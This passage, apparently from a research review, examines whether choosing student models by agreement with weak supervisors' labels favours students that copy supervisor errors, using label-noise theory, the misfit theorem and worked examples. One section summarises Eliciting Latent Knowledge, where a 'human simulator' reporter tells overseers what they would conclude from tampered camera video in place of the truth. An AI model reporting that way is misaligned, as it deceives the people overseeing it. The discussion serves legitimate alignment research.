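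Their worst-case bounds are correspondingly loose. If 40% of labels move to one particular wrong class and the best noisy accuracy is 50%, the selected model could be as much as 33 points less accurate than the best available model. In one experiment, they trained decision trees of increasing depth on data with about 42% of this kind of noise, and the tree with the highest noisy accuracy was 18 points less accurate than the best tree. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

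They attribute the difference to how neural networks learn. If every type of mistake becomes rarer until a certain epoch and more common after it, noisy and true accuracy must both peak at that epoch, however much each type of mistake lowers them. On a three-class version of MNIST, the two types of mistake were rarest at epochs 5 and 6. This is a plausible explanation for checkpoints of one run, but it doesn't apply to comparisons between separate runs with different loss functions or settings, whose mistakes may differ in kind from the start.

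Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, identifies a further problem for class-dependent noise when the input doesn't fully determine the answer. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a perfect classifier exists. Let $\rho_0$ be the chance that a label of class 0 becomes 1, and $\rho_1$ the chance of the reverse. The best classifier for the noisy labels then answers 1 when the true probability of class 1 exceeds

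$$\frac{\tfrac12 - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

instead of one half. For the matrix above this threshold is 0.4, so on an input with a 45% chance of belonging to class 1, a student that learns the noisy labels perfectly gives the wrong answer. All candidates tend to learn the same shifted threshold, and validation labels with the same noise can't reveal it. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are equal, the threshold stays at one half.

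### Errors that depend on the input

The most serious difficulty is that weak supervisors' errors are input-dependent (also called instance-dependent) rather than class-dependent, meaning that the chance of a wrong label varies between items of the same class. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, treat this as the more realistic model of human annotation too, because some images of a disease are much easier to mislabel than others.

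A trained supervisor's errors depend on the question as strongly as they can. If it gives a fixed answer to each question, it is either always right or always wrong on that question, and where it is wrong, the correct label has probability 0. The labels in the experiments of Burns and colleagues also violate the assumption of class-dependent noise. Under that assumption, no student can be expected to match new weak labels more often than the supervisor is right, but many of their students did. The supervisors' errors must therefore have followed patterns in the questions that the students could learn.

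Consider again the supervisor that accepts any answer repeating words from the question. Suppose it marks 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct and 500 incorrect. It accepts all the correct ones, and among the incorrect ones it accepts the 150 that repeat the question's words and rejects the other 350. Its accuracy is 85%, and its transition matrix meets Chen and colleagues' second condition:

| True status | Accepted | Rejected |
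|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect answer | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Now compare three students. One marks every answer correctly, another wrongly accepts 75 of the 150 answers that repeat the question, and the last has learned the supervisor's habit completely. The third column gives the agreement that the class-dependent formula predicts from this matrix, and the fourth gives the agreement they actually get:

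| Student | Accuracy | Agreement if errors were random within each class | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Half the habit | 92.5% | 82% | 92.5% |
| The whole habit | 85% | 79% | 100% |

Both columns have the same transition matrix and student accuracies, but the order of the students is reversed. Under the formula, a student that wrongly accepts 150 answers would usually accept ones that the supervisor had rejected. Here it accepts exactly the ones that the supervisor accepted, and each one adds a match.

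Some theories of label noise allow errors to depend on the input, but they need a condition that holds for each input separately. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the probabilities of the two possible label flips to add up to less than 1 at every input, so that the label is informative there and not just on average. A supervisor that gives a fixed answer to each question doesn't meet this condition at any input. If it always says yes to a question, a true no becomes a yes with probability 1 and a true yes never changes, so the two probabilities add up to exactly 1.

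Toner and Storkey prove a similar result for class-preserving noise. Even if the noise varies with the input, a classifier that is as accurate as possible also has the highest expected noisy accuracy. The guarantee fails when the wrong label is more likely than the right one for some inputs, as it is wherever a fixed supervisor makes an error.

Their algebra also isolates the quantity that decides whether imperfect candidates keep their order. Let $\eta_x$ be the chance of a wrong label at input $x$, $\eta$ its average, and $g$ equal to 1 where the student is right and 0 where it is wrong. For two possible answers and equal flip rates in both directions at each input,

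$$\text{disagreement} = (1-2\eta)\,\text{error} + \eta + 2\,\text{Cov}(g, \eta_x)$$

The last term, a covariance, is positive if the student tends to be right where labels are often wrong, and negative if it tends to be wrong on the same inputs as the labeller. For a supervisor with fixed answers, $\eta_x$ is 1 on its errors and 0 elsewhere, so the equation becomes the identity from the previous section. Toner and Storkey concede that the simple case of zero covariance may not hold for classifiers trained on noisy labels, since the noise shaped what they learned.

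One of their ten datasets comes closer than the others to weak supervision. They trained a linear classifier on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and randomly replaced some of the correct labels with its answers, which were right only 28% of the time. This was the only dataset on which stopping on noisy labels did worse than stopping on clean labels with all six loss functions. The average gap was between 0.5 and 2.6 points for five of them and 21 points for the sixth, squared error, with very large variation between runs.

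Most of these gaps are small, and some are within the variation between runs. However, the experiment is considerably easier than weak-to-strong learning, because any image could keep its correct label, including those that the linear classifier got wrong. In weak-to-strong learning, the weak supervisor supplies all the labels. Stronger input-dependent errors can make the noisy score rank two classifiers in the wrong order, as it did on the photographs that Bernhardt and colleagues relabelled.

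Their explanation for neural networks may also fail with a weak supervisor. A student can start copying the supervisor's errors while it is still correcting needless mistakes of its own. Agreement rises throughout this period, because both changes make more of the student's answers match the weak labels, but accuracy starts to fall once the new copied errors outnumber the needless mistakes it corrects.

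### The case for using the rule anyway

Supporters of the rule can accept all this and still recommend it, because it needs no correct labels and reliably catches the worst candidates. Chen and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 models with DMI, a loss function designed to resist label noise. With 40% noise between similar classes, the models' final accuracy averaged 10.35%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. The checkpoints chosen on noisy validation labels averaged 89.04%. Weak validation labels can reveal such a collapse whatever kind of errors the supervisor makes, as long as the supervisor is much better than chance.

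Early stopping on noisy labels also limits memorisation. On MNIST with 80% noise, it raised accuracy from 34% to 88%. Failing to stop in time can easily reduce accuracy more than a bias toward copying does, especially with small training sets and long runs.

Some evidence also suggests that noisy validation data can replace a fair number of clean labels. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, a 2025 paper on learning from noisy labels, found that a noisy validation set on CIFAR-10 was about as useful as 1,500 to 3,000 additional clean examples, though the task was correcting training labels, not choosing a model. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) reports that most of its methods did better when tuning and early stopping used clean validation labels rather than noisy ones. *crowd-hpo* (2025), which studies how to tune models on labels from crowd workers, notes a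 lack of research on tuning with noisy validation sets.

It is less clear that the rule is the best option for someone without correct labels. Nikolaou proposes choosing among large models by their stability, which involves training two copies of each candidate on separate halves of the data and keeping the candidate whose copies agree most often on unlabelled inputs. On 15 real datasets with added label noise, the accuracy gap between the chosen candidate and the best one was 60% smaller with this method than with the usual held-out validation. The method also needs no validation labels, so a student gains nothing directly from matching the supervisor's answers.

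Nikolaou acknowledges that stability can't detect an error that all candidates share, and a weak supervisor can produce an even harder case. If one candidate learns to accept answers that repeat the question's words, both of its copies will probably learn to do so, because the supervisor's labels follow the same pattern in both halves of the data. The copies would then agree on the answers that the supervisor got wrong.

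## The view that the criterion favours students that copy

The argument against the agreement criterion is that training on weak labels moves a student toward its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, and the criterion measures how close the student has come. A researcher who follows the criterion therefore tends to keep the student that copies its supervisor most.

### Training and selection have the same target

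The loss functions that researchers normally use explain why unlimited data would lead to the perfect imitation that Burns and colleagues describe. Let $f_w(x)$ be the supervisor's answer to question $x$ and $f(x)$ the student's. With squared loss, the average over all possible questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - f_w(x))^2\right]$$

This is zero if the student always gives the supervisor's answer, and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy is also lowest when the two are identical, even if the supervisor's labels are probabilities. With unlimited data the training loss equals this average, so a sufficiently flexible student trained for long enough becomes a copy of its supervisor.

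The loss on held-out weak labels estimates the same average as the training loss, from a smaller sample. It can reveal that a student has memorised its training examples, but its minimum is in the same place. A trained supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question, so its errors are predictable in principle and the best possible fit is the supervisor itself.

### A model that predicts the human's answer

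*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem in which people provide the labels. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans with good-looking videos would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

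To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so it may contain the information that the people lack. Christiano and colleagues consider training a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. They compare two reporters that might result:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into terms that people understand.
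- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

People label the training examples, so the human simulator reproduces the labels by definition. If a labeller makes a mistake, training favours the simulator because it repeats the mistake.

Held-out labels from the same people also favour the simulator. Suppose that they label 1,000 held-out questions, get 950 right and are fooled by the camera on the other 50. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels. The direct translator answers every question correctly and matches 950, so a researcher who selects by agreement keeps the simulator. If the researcher removes those 50 questions, both reporters match all 950 remaining labels. More careful labelling can therefore produce a tie, but it can't put the translator ahead.

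Christiano and colleagues are mainly concerned with the tie between the two reporters. Their simplest training method uses only situations that people can judge with confidence, so both reporters have the same training loss. They don't claim that training would usually produce the simulator. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so the simulator is a problem for them whenever the labels don't rule it out. A real model would also predict its labellers imperfectly, so it would score lower on agreement than the simulator.

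### An error that the student learns slowly

The argument about unlimited data describes where training ends. A small example shows what can happen on the way there. Suppose that a task has two numerical components and the correct answer is (1, 0). The supervisor answers (1, 0.5), so it gets the first component right and the second wrong, and its squared error is 0.25. The student starts at (0, 0) and moves toward the supervisor's answer, learning the first component at rate 1 and the second at rate 0.1. At time $t$ its answer is

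$$\left(1 - e^{-t},\; 0.5\,(1 - e^{-0.1t})\right)$$

Its true error and its misfit, measured against the supervisor's answer, are then

$$\text{true error} = e^{-2t} + 0.25\,(1 - e^{-0.1t})^2$$

$$\text{misfit} = e^{-2t} + 0.25\,e^{-0.2t}$$

A student trained on the truth would reach an error of 0, which serves as the strong ceiling for the last column:

| Time | True error | Misfit to the supervisor | PGR, in squared error |
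|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.340 | 0.45 |
| 2.7 | 0.0185 | 0.150 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.092 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

At time 2.7 the student's answer is about (0.93, 0.12), and its true error is more than 13 times smaller than the supervisor's. After that, the student has little left to learn about the first component, and further training mainly brings it closer to the supervisor's mistake, so its true error rises back to 0.25. But the misfit is a sum of two terms that both keep shrinking, so it falls throughout training. A researcher who checks held-out weak labels will therefore always prefer the latest checkpoint.

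The outcome depends on the student learning the error more slowly than the correct component. If the two rates are swapped, the true error falls throughout training and approaches 0.25 from above. The latest checkpoint is then the best, so the criterion does no harm, but the student never beats its supervisor. If the rates are equal, the true error is lowest, at 0.2, when the student is 80% of the way to the supervisor's answer. In a long enough run, selecting by the criterion loses any advantage the student could have had over the supervisor.

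The example is a small case of a general equation. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, where the supervisor is narrow and the student extremely wide. The supervisor's answers break down into components, which are patterns of increasing complexity across the possible inputs. At time $t$ the student has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$ of component $i$, where $\psi_i$ is the rate for that component. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, the time needed to learn a pattern of degree $k$ grows roughly as $d^{k+1}$, so complex patterns take far longer than simple ones. When the truth is a simple pattern, the student can learn it before it learns the more complex part of the supervisor's errors.

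Without early stopping, the student's error in this model ends up equal to the supervisor's. As in the example, the student gets closer to the supervisor in every component throughout training, so the weak loss can't be used to find the best time to stop. Oliveira and Paquette also find that a student's error is never lower than the square of its supervisor's, on a scale where answering 0 to everything gives an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best.

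When the target has a single degree, the student can come within a constant factor of this limit, but the stopping time depends on that degree and on the size of the supervisor's error. Someone with only weak labels would have to estimate both. When the target mixes several degrees, its parts may need incompatible stopping times. Oliveira and Paquette prove these results for equations that approximate the networks, and for the standard ReLU activation they assume that the approximation holds. Their simulations match the equations closely.

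*From Linear to Nonlinear*, the source of the early-stopping theorem described earlier, covers classification of items that contain easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor can learn only the easy signals, so it correctly labels almost every item that contains one and guesses on the rest. The student learns the hard signals from items that contain both kinds, because almost all of those items are labelled correctly, and can then classify the items on which the supervisor guessed.

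Further training can undo this. Once the student is confident about the correctly labelled items, they contribute little to each update, so the wrongly labelled ones begin to dominate and push the student away from the hard signals it has learned. In a simulation with a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, a student trained on 20,000 weak labels came close to perfect test accuracy early on. With more training, it matched more of its training labels and lost test accuracy. The paper gives its explanation for the decline as an intuition and does not prove it.

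Held-out agreement would help little in this setting. On items with only hard signals, a student that answers everything correctly and a student that guesses independently both match half of the supervisor's guesses.

### Overfitting in trained models

In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy fall early in training when the student was much larger than its supervisor. When the two were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training, and the last checkpoint was also the best. The language tasks showed similar overfitting, and early stopping there recovered more of the performance gap with ground-truth labels than with weak labels. The risk therefore seems greatest in the case the experiments are meant to represent, where a student is far more capable than the person supervising it.

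An experiment on handwritten digits in *From Linear to Nonlinear* gives some support to the argument about unlimited data. The student trained for 300 epochs on labels from a supervisor that was about 86% accurate. On average over five runs, the student was 1.4 points worse than the supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500. The standard deviation of the student's accuracy between runs was 1.2 to 4 points, so the smaller lead at 2,500 labels may be partly chance.

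*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect on mathematics. The supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, solved training questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the student, Llama 3 70B, trained on those solutions for two epochs. The student got 75.2% of the test questions right, a PGR of only 0.07. The researchers then had the supervisor answer each training question ten times and discarded the questions on which its answers varied too much. A student trained on the remaining solutions got 80.3% right, a PGR of 0.99. With two DeepSeek models, the same procedure raised PGR from 0.51 to 0.83.

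Shi and colleagues attribute the low starting values to students overfitting the supervisor's wrong answers. The improvement after filtering fits this explanation, but it doesn't show whether the students had memorised individual wrong solutions or learned general patterns in the supervisor's errors. Their first PGR figures also look more dramatic than the accuracies because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only about 5.6 points.

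Stricter filtering removed more wrong answers, but it also removed difficult questions and some topics, and beyond a certain point the students got worse. The best threshold differed considerably between tasks, and Shi and colleagues leave the question of how to choose it automatically to future work. Choosing the threshold by agreement with unfiltered weak labels would tend to favour students trained on all of the supervisor's mistakes.

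### Settings that keep the student from copying

Other training settings raise the same difficulty, and the simplest is a penalty on large coefficients. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty. They show that the student can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's penalty was too small for the noise in its data. If the student also has more examples than coefficients, it does so with any positive penalty below a certain limit.

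The answers from the previous example show how the criterion handles this choice. Treat the supervisor's (1, 0.5) as two coefficients and the true values as (1, 0), and give the student so many examples that a penalty of $\lambda$ simply divides the supervisor's coefficients by $1 + \lambda$:

| Penalty | Student | True error | Misfit to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
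| 0.25 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A penalty of 0.25 gives the better student, but a researcher selecting by misfit chooses no penalty and gets an exact copy of the supervisor. Moniri and Hassani prove that no student of this kind can beat the supervisor if the supervisor's own penalty was large enough, so in that case the researcher loses nothing by choosing the copy.

The auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used on language tasks also has a setting that controls copying. For a yes-or-no question, let $f_w(x)$ be the probability of "yes" according to the supervisor and $f(x)$ the probability according to the student. Let $\hat f_t(x)$ be the student's own answer in rounded form, which is 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

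$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f_t)$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's own answer. This is the same as training the student on a single blended label:

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ steadily from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels had the most influence at the start. They also adjusted $t$ so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which uses the fact that the two answers were equally common. The adjustment made little difference in most settings and helped considerably in a few.

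Suppose that the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student currently gives it 0.7. Taking this question by itself, with a threshold of 0.5, the student eventually settles as follows:

| $\alpha$ | First blended label | Where the student settles | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |

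At $\alpha = 0.25$ the blended label pulls the student below the threshold. Its rounded answer then changes to "no", and the label drops to 0.15. If $\alpha$ is above 0.375, the student keeps its "yes" however long it trains, so the argument about unlimited data no longer applies to this question. This effect depends on the rounding. If the second term used the student's unrounded probability, it would only slow the student's approach to the weak label, and the student would still end up at 0.2.

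The loss preserves the student's disagreement even when the supervisor's "no" was correct. It therefore helps only when the student's confident disagreements are mostly right, which is more likely when the student is far more capable than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

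In the experiments, a positive $\alpha$ lowered held-out agreement, mostly on the supervisor's mistakes, though it might have raised agreement if it had reduced memorisation enough. Selecting by agreement therefore pushes $\alpha$ toward zero. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, choosing $\alpha = 0$ would have given up the improvement from 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

### Short training and limited data

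The main reply is that real students rarely train long enough, or on enough data, to become copies. In the example with two components, suppose the student learns the supervisor's error at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Its true error at time 10 is then about 0.002, and it has recovered 99% of the gap. If the run ended there, the latest checkpoint would be an excellent choice even though the misfit was still falling.

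With limited data, a student can fit its supervisor's wrong labels and still be more accurate than the supervisor. In the simulation from *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student trained to the end on 2,000 weak labels did better than its supervisor. It could fit the wrong labels by memorising noise specific to each example, which did little damage to what it had learned about the signals. With only 75 labels, the same procedure produced a student about as accurate as the supervisor.

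Burns and colleagues suspect that large pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when training data are limited. They tried several standard regularisation methods on the student, such as stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and found no significant improvement. They suggest that regularisation could matter more where students fit the weak labels well.

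This reply works best when the researcher fixes the length of training and the amount of data in advance. Students have little time to learn to copy in two epochs. But if the researcher also uses agreement to choose between two epochs and ten, or between a small and a large set of weak labels, they will tend to choose the conditions in which students copy more.

It also assumes that students predict their supervisors poorly, which may not hold when the supervisors are people. The students in these experiments were not pretrained to imitate small models, but future models will probably learn a great deal about what people think and say. Burns and colleagues therefore expect imitation to be a more serious problem for such models, so their results may look too favourable.

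## The view that disagreement is a sign of improvement

In the previous section, students lost their advantage as they moved closer to their supervisors. Some theoretical work treats the disagreement that remains after training as a measure of how much the student has improved on its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student's true error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the student's misfit to the weak labels. A researcher who ignored the conditions would choose the student that matches the weak labels least, the opposite of what the agreement criterion recommends.

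### The misfit theorem

The theorem covers tasks in which the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the correct answer. Training changes only the student's final layer, which sits on top of a fixed pretrained network. The student's class is the set of functions it can become through this training.

The theorem has three conditions. The class must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class also belongs to it. Linear functions of a fixed set of features meet this condition. The class must also contain the true function. Finally, the student must be the member of the class that fits the weak labels best over all possible questions, not just over a training sample. Charikar and colleagues assume nothing about the supervisor. If $W$ is the supervisor's true error, $S$ the student's true error and $M$ the misfit, then

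$$S \le W - M$$

Let $f$ be the student's answer, $f_w$ the supervisor's and $f^*$ the correct one. The proof compares the student with slightly different students whose answers lie between $f$ and $f^*$.

1. Move the student a fraction $t$ of the way toward the truth, which gives $f + t(f^* - f)$. The class is convex and contains both $f$ and $f^*$, so it also contains this new function.
2. The new function can't be closer to the supervisor than $f$ is, because $f$ is the closest member of the class. Its misfit is $M - 2tc + t^2S$, where $c = \mathbb{E}[(f_w - f)(f^* - f)]$, so $-2c + tS$ can't be negative.
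3. This holds for every $t$ between 0 and 1, however small, so $c$ is zero or negative.
4. The supervisor's error is the average of $\left((f_w - f) - (f^* - f)\right)^2$, which equals $M + S - 2c$. Since $c$ isn't positive, $W$ is at least $M + S$.

Geometrically, the student, the supervisor and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the class consists of all linear functions of the features, the student could also have moved directly away from the truth without leaving the class. The same argument then shows that $c$ can't be negative either, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and $S = W - M$.

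Suppose that each question has two features, $a$ and $b$, which are independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The correct answer is $10a$ and the supervisor answers $13a + 4b$. Its error is $3a + 4b$, and the average square of this is $9 + 16 = 25$. Two students train on its answers until they fit them as well as they can:

| Student | Features it can use | Answer after training | True error | Misfit |
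|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $a$ | $13a$ | 9 | 16 |
| Broad | $a$ and $b$ | $13a + 4b$ | 25 | 0 |

Both classes contain the true function. The narrow student can't represent the supervisor's mistake about $b$, so it inherits only the mistake about $a$. The broad student can represent both mistakes and copies them. A researcher who selects by agreement chooses the broad student, whose true error is almost three times the narrow student's.

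In practice, the student's function class rarely contains the true function exactly, and the student sees a limited number of weak labels. Charikar and colleagues show that the inequality still holds approximately, with some additional error. One part of this error grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest true error that any member of the class can reach. The rest shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

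In their simulations, a randomly generated network supplied the correct answers, a two-layer network was the supervisor and an eight-layer network was the student. Across 100 tasks, the student's gain over its supervisor was almost exactly equal to the misfit. This remained true when they passed the student's output through a nonlinear function, which makes the student's function class non-convex, so the theorem does not apply.

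### A rule for choosing among students

Charikar and colleagues also propose a way to choose among students that have different supervisors. For each student, the researcher subtracts the misfit from the supervisor's true error and keeps the student with the smallest result. This difference is the theorem's upper limit on the student's error, so the rule chooses the student with the best guarantee.

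They tested it on three datasets of molecules and their physical properties, such as solubility. The student was always MolBERT, a language model pretrained on descriptions of molecules. The eight supervisors were much smaller models, whose internal representations had between 8 and 96 dimensions. The table gives averages over three ways of splitting the data:

| Dataset | Supervisor size that the rule chose | True error of that student | Lowest true error among the eight |
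|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 1.071 | 1.071 |
| ESOL | 96 | 1.391 | 1.391 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | 4.997 | 3.840 (size 64) |

The rule chose the best student on two of the three datasets. On FreeSolv it chose the fourth best, with an error about 30% above the lowest, although results there varied considerably between splits. The rule's ordering of the students correlated positively with the true ordering on all three datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 on Lipop, 0.64 on ESOL and 0.57 on FreeSolv.

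The supervisor's error minus the misfit was much less reliable as an upper bound on the student's error. All 24 students had a true error higher than this bound. On ESOL the bound was as low as −0.888, although a squared error cannot be negative. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the additional error terms must have been substantial in such cases.

It is also unclear how much the misfit contributed to these choices. Always choosing the student with the largest supervisor gives the same result on Lipop and ESOL, and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an average error of 4.783. The FreeSolv figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.279 across the three splits.

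The more serious problem for someone with only weak labels is that the rule requires each supervisor's true error. Estimating it takes correctly labelled examples, and a researcher who had those could measure the students' errors directly.

If all the candidates share one supervisor, $W$ is the same for each of them and doesn't affect the choice. The rule then reduces to choosing the student with the largest misfit, which is the exact opposite of the agreement criterion. The researcher can calculate the misfit from weak labels alone.

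### Larger students with more misfit

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to classification with cross-entropy. They measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability is from another and depends on the order of the two. With the student's probability first, their inequality for yes-or-no questions is

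$$\text{CE}(f^*, f) \le \text{CE}(f^*, f_w) - \text{KL}(f \,\|\, f_w) + O(1/\sqrt{k})$$

where all terms are averages over questions. The usual training loss puts the weak label first instead. The difference matters when one of the two is much more confident than the other. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.99, the reversed divergence is 0.64 and the usual one is 1.61. The reversed loss therefore penalises a student less for being confident where its supervisor is unsure.

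The last term depends on $k$ because an ordinary classification layer doesn't form a convex class. Averaging the probabilities from two such layers generally gives probabilities that no single layer can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore have the student learn a weighted average of $k$ layers, and that term shrinks as $k$ grows. They used 100 layers in their main experiments.

In their language experiments, the supervisor was GPT-2 and the students were its larger versions, gpt2-medium, gpt2-large and gpt2-xl. They split the training data in half, as Burns and colleagues did, and used three question-answering datasets (BoolQ, SciQ and CosmosQA) and a set of Amazon reviews. On all four, misfit rose and test loss fell with each increase in student size. Accuracy also stayed the same or improved at each step on every dataset except BoolQ. Two image datasets showed the same pattern, with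 AlexNet as the supervisor and two more capable vision models as students.

Choosing the student with the lowest misfit would therefore have meant keeping gpt2-medium on every language dataset, where it had the highest test loss of the three each time. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students agree less with their supervisors. But the evidence is limited because misfit and performance both increased with model size, so choosing the largest student would have worked equally well, and there was no comparison between students of the same size. The theorem also applies only to loss, not accuracy.

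The misfit was consistently larger than the reduction in loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to a failure of the assumption that the student's class contains the truth, since even students trained on ground truth had considerable loss. When they replaced the correct answers with the predictions of the best student trained on ground truth, the gain matched the misfit much more closely. This supports their explanation, but someone without correct labels can't make the same adjustment.

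The later paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) bounds the expected error over possible models as well as over the data. The bound's remainder term vanishes when the student is close to its "posterior mean teacher", roughly the average of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. The link between misfit and gain is therefore most reliable when the student smooths out the peculiarities of its own supervisor.

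### Why both rules can be right

Under the theorem, higher misfit is better, but one condition is that the student has made its misfit as low as possible. These are consistent because the student minimises misfit within its own class, while comparing narrow and broad students means comparing different classes.

Within a class, closer agreement does give a better guarantee. Let $M_0$ be the lowest misfit that any member of the class can reach. A step in the proof of the finite-sample theorem implies that a student with misfit $M_0 + \delta$ is at a squared distance of at most $\delta$ from the best-fitting member. If the class contains the truth, it follows that

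$$\sqrt{S} \le \sqrt{W - M_0} + \sqrt{\delta}$$

For the narrow student, $M_0$ is 16 and the limit on $\sqrt{S}$ is $3 + \sqrt{\delta}$. A student that answers $12a$ and one that answers $14a$ both have a misfit of 17, so $\delta$ is 1 and their true errors can be at most 16. The actual errors are 4 for the first and 16 for the second. A student that has barely started to learn answers $a$, with a misfit of 160 and a true error of 81, so agreement correctly identifies this failed run.

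However, the guarantee doesn't make the best-fitting member the most accurate one. A student that answers $10a$ has no true error, but its misfit is 25, so the researcher would prefer the student that answers $13a$. During training the student may pass through $10a$ on its way to $13a$, in which case choosing when to stop the run raises the difficulty described in the previous section.

When students come from different model classes, closer agreement with the supervisor can mean a larger true error. If a broad class includes everything in a narrow one, its best-fitting member can't have a higher misfit. When both classes contain the truth, the broad class's extra flexibility doesn't help the student represent it, but may let the student copy more of the supervisor's errors. If both classes are also linear, each student's true error is exactly $W - M$, so ranking fully trained students by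 agreement puts them in exactly the wrong order.

This gives a rough way to sort a researcher's choices. Students trained with different random seeds, or with different learning rates until the loss stops falling, usually come from the same class, so differences in their agreement with the weak labels mostly reflect how well training went. Changing the pretrained model, training more of its layers, or loosening a limit on the size of its coefficients changes the class, so lower misfit may come from a greater ability to copy the supervisor.

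An ordinary search over settings combines both kinds of change. For a linear class, a candidate's misfit is the sum of the class minimum $M_0$ and the candidate's squared distance from the best-fitting member, but the researcher sees only the total. For example, a broad student that hasn't finished training might answer $9a + 4b$. Its misfit is 16, the same as the fully trained narrow student's, but its true error is 17 instead of 9. The researcher therefore can't interpret the misfit without also knowing how well each candidate could have fitted the weak labels.

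### When misfit measures a loss

Choosing the student with the largest misfit fails badly if some candidates are poor. In the example with two features, a student that can use only $b$ learns to answer $4b$, which gives it a misfit of 169 and a true error of 116. It has by far the highest misfit of the three trained students, and also by far the highest error, because its class doesn't contain the truth.

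The squared-loss identity from the section on scoring shows what separates this student from the narrow one. Let $I$ be the average product of the student's and the supervisor's errors. Rearranging the identity gives

$$W - S = M + 2(I - S)$$

The gain equals the misfit if $I = S$. This holds when the student inherited all of its error from the supervisor and the rest of the supervisor's error is unrelated to the inherited part, as is the case for the narrow student. The theorem's conditions ensure that $I$ is at least $S$, so the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

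If a student's errors are unrelated to the supervisor's, $I$ is zero. A student that answers $10a$ plus a random $+10$ or $-10$ has a true error of 100 and a misfit of 125, so its gain is −75. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions also produces high disagreement, since a guesser matches only half of the weak labels on average. A researcher who selected for disagreement alone would tend to choose failed runs.

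Charikar and colleagues showed a related failure by swapping the two models' roles, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. The supervisor's answers were now close to the truth, so the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The plots of gain against misfit were mirror images of the original ones.

The same thing happened without swapping the models' roles when Charikar and colleagues reduced the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network then learned a worse representation than the two-layer one, and as a student it lost accuracy in proportion to its misfit. The larger model is not always the stronger one, and the weak labels can't be used to tell when it is the weaker.

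A researcher who knows roughly how inaccurate the supervisor is can partly check whether the theorem's conditions hold. True error can't be negative, so the theorem implies that the misfit is never larger than the supervisor's error. If the misfit is 169 and the supervisor's error is about 25, at least one condition fails. Passing the check doesn't show that the conditions hold, since a student can make serious errors of its own and still have a small misfit.

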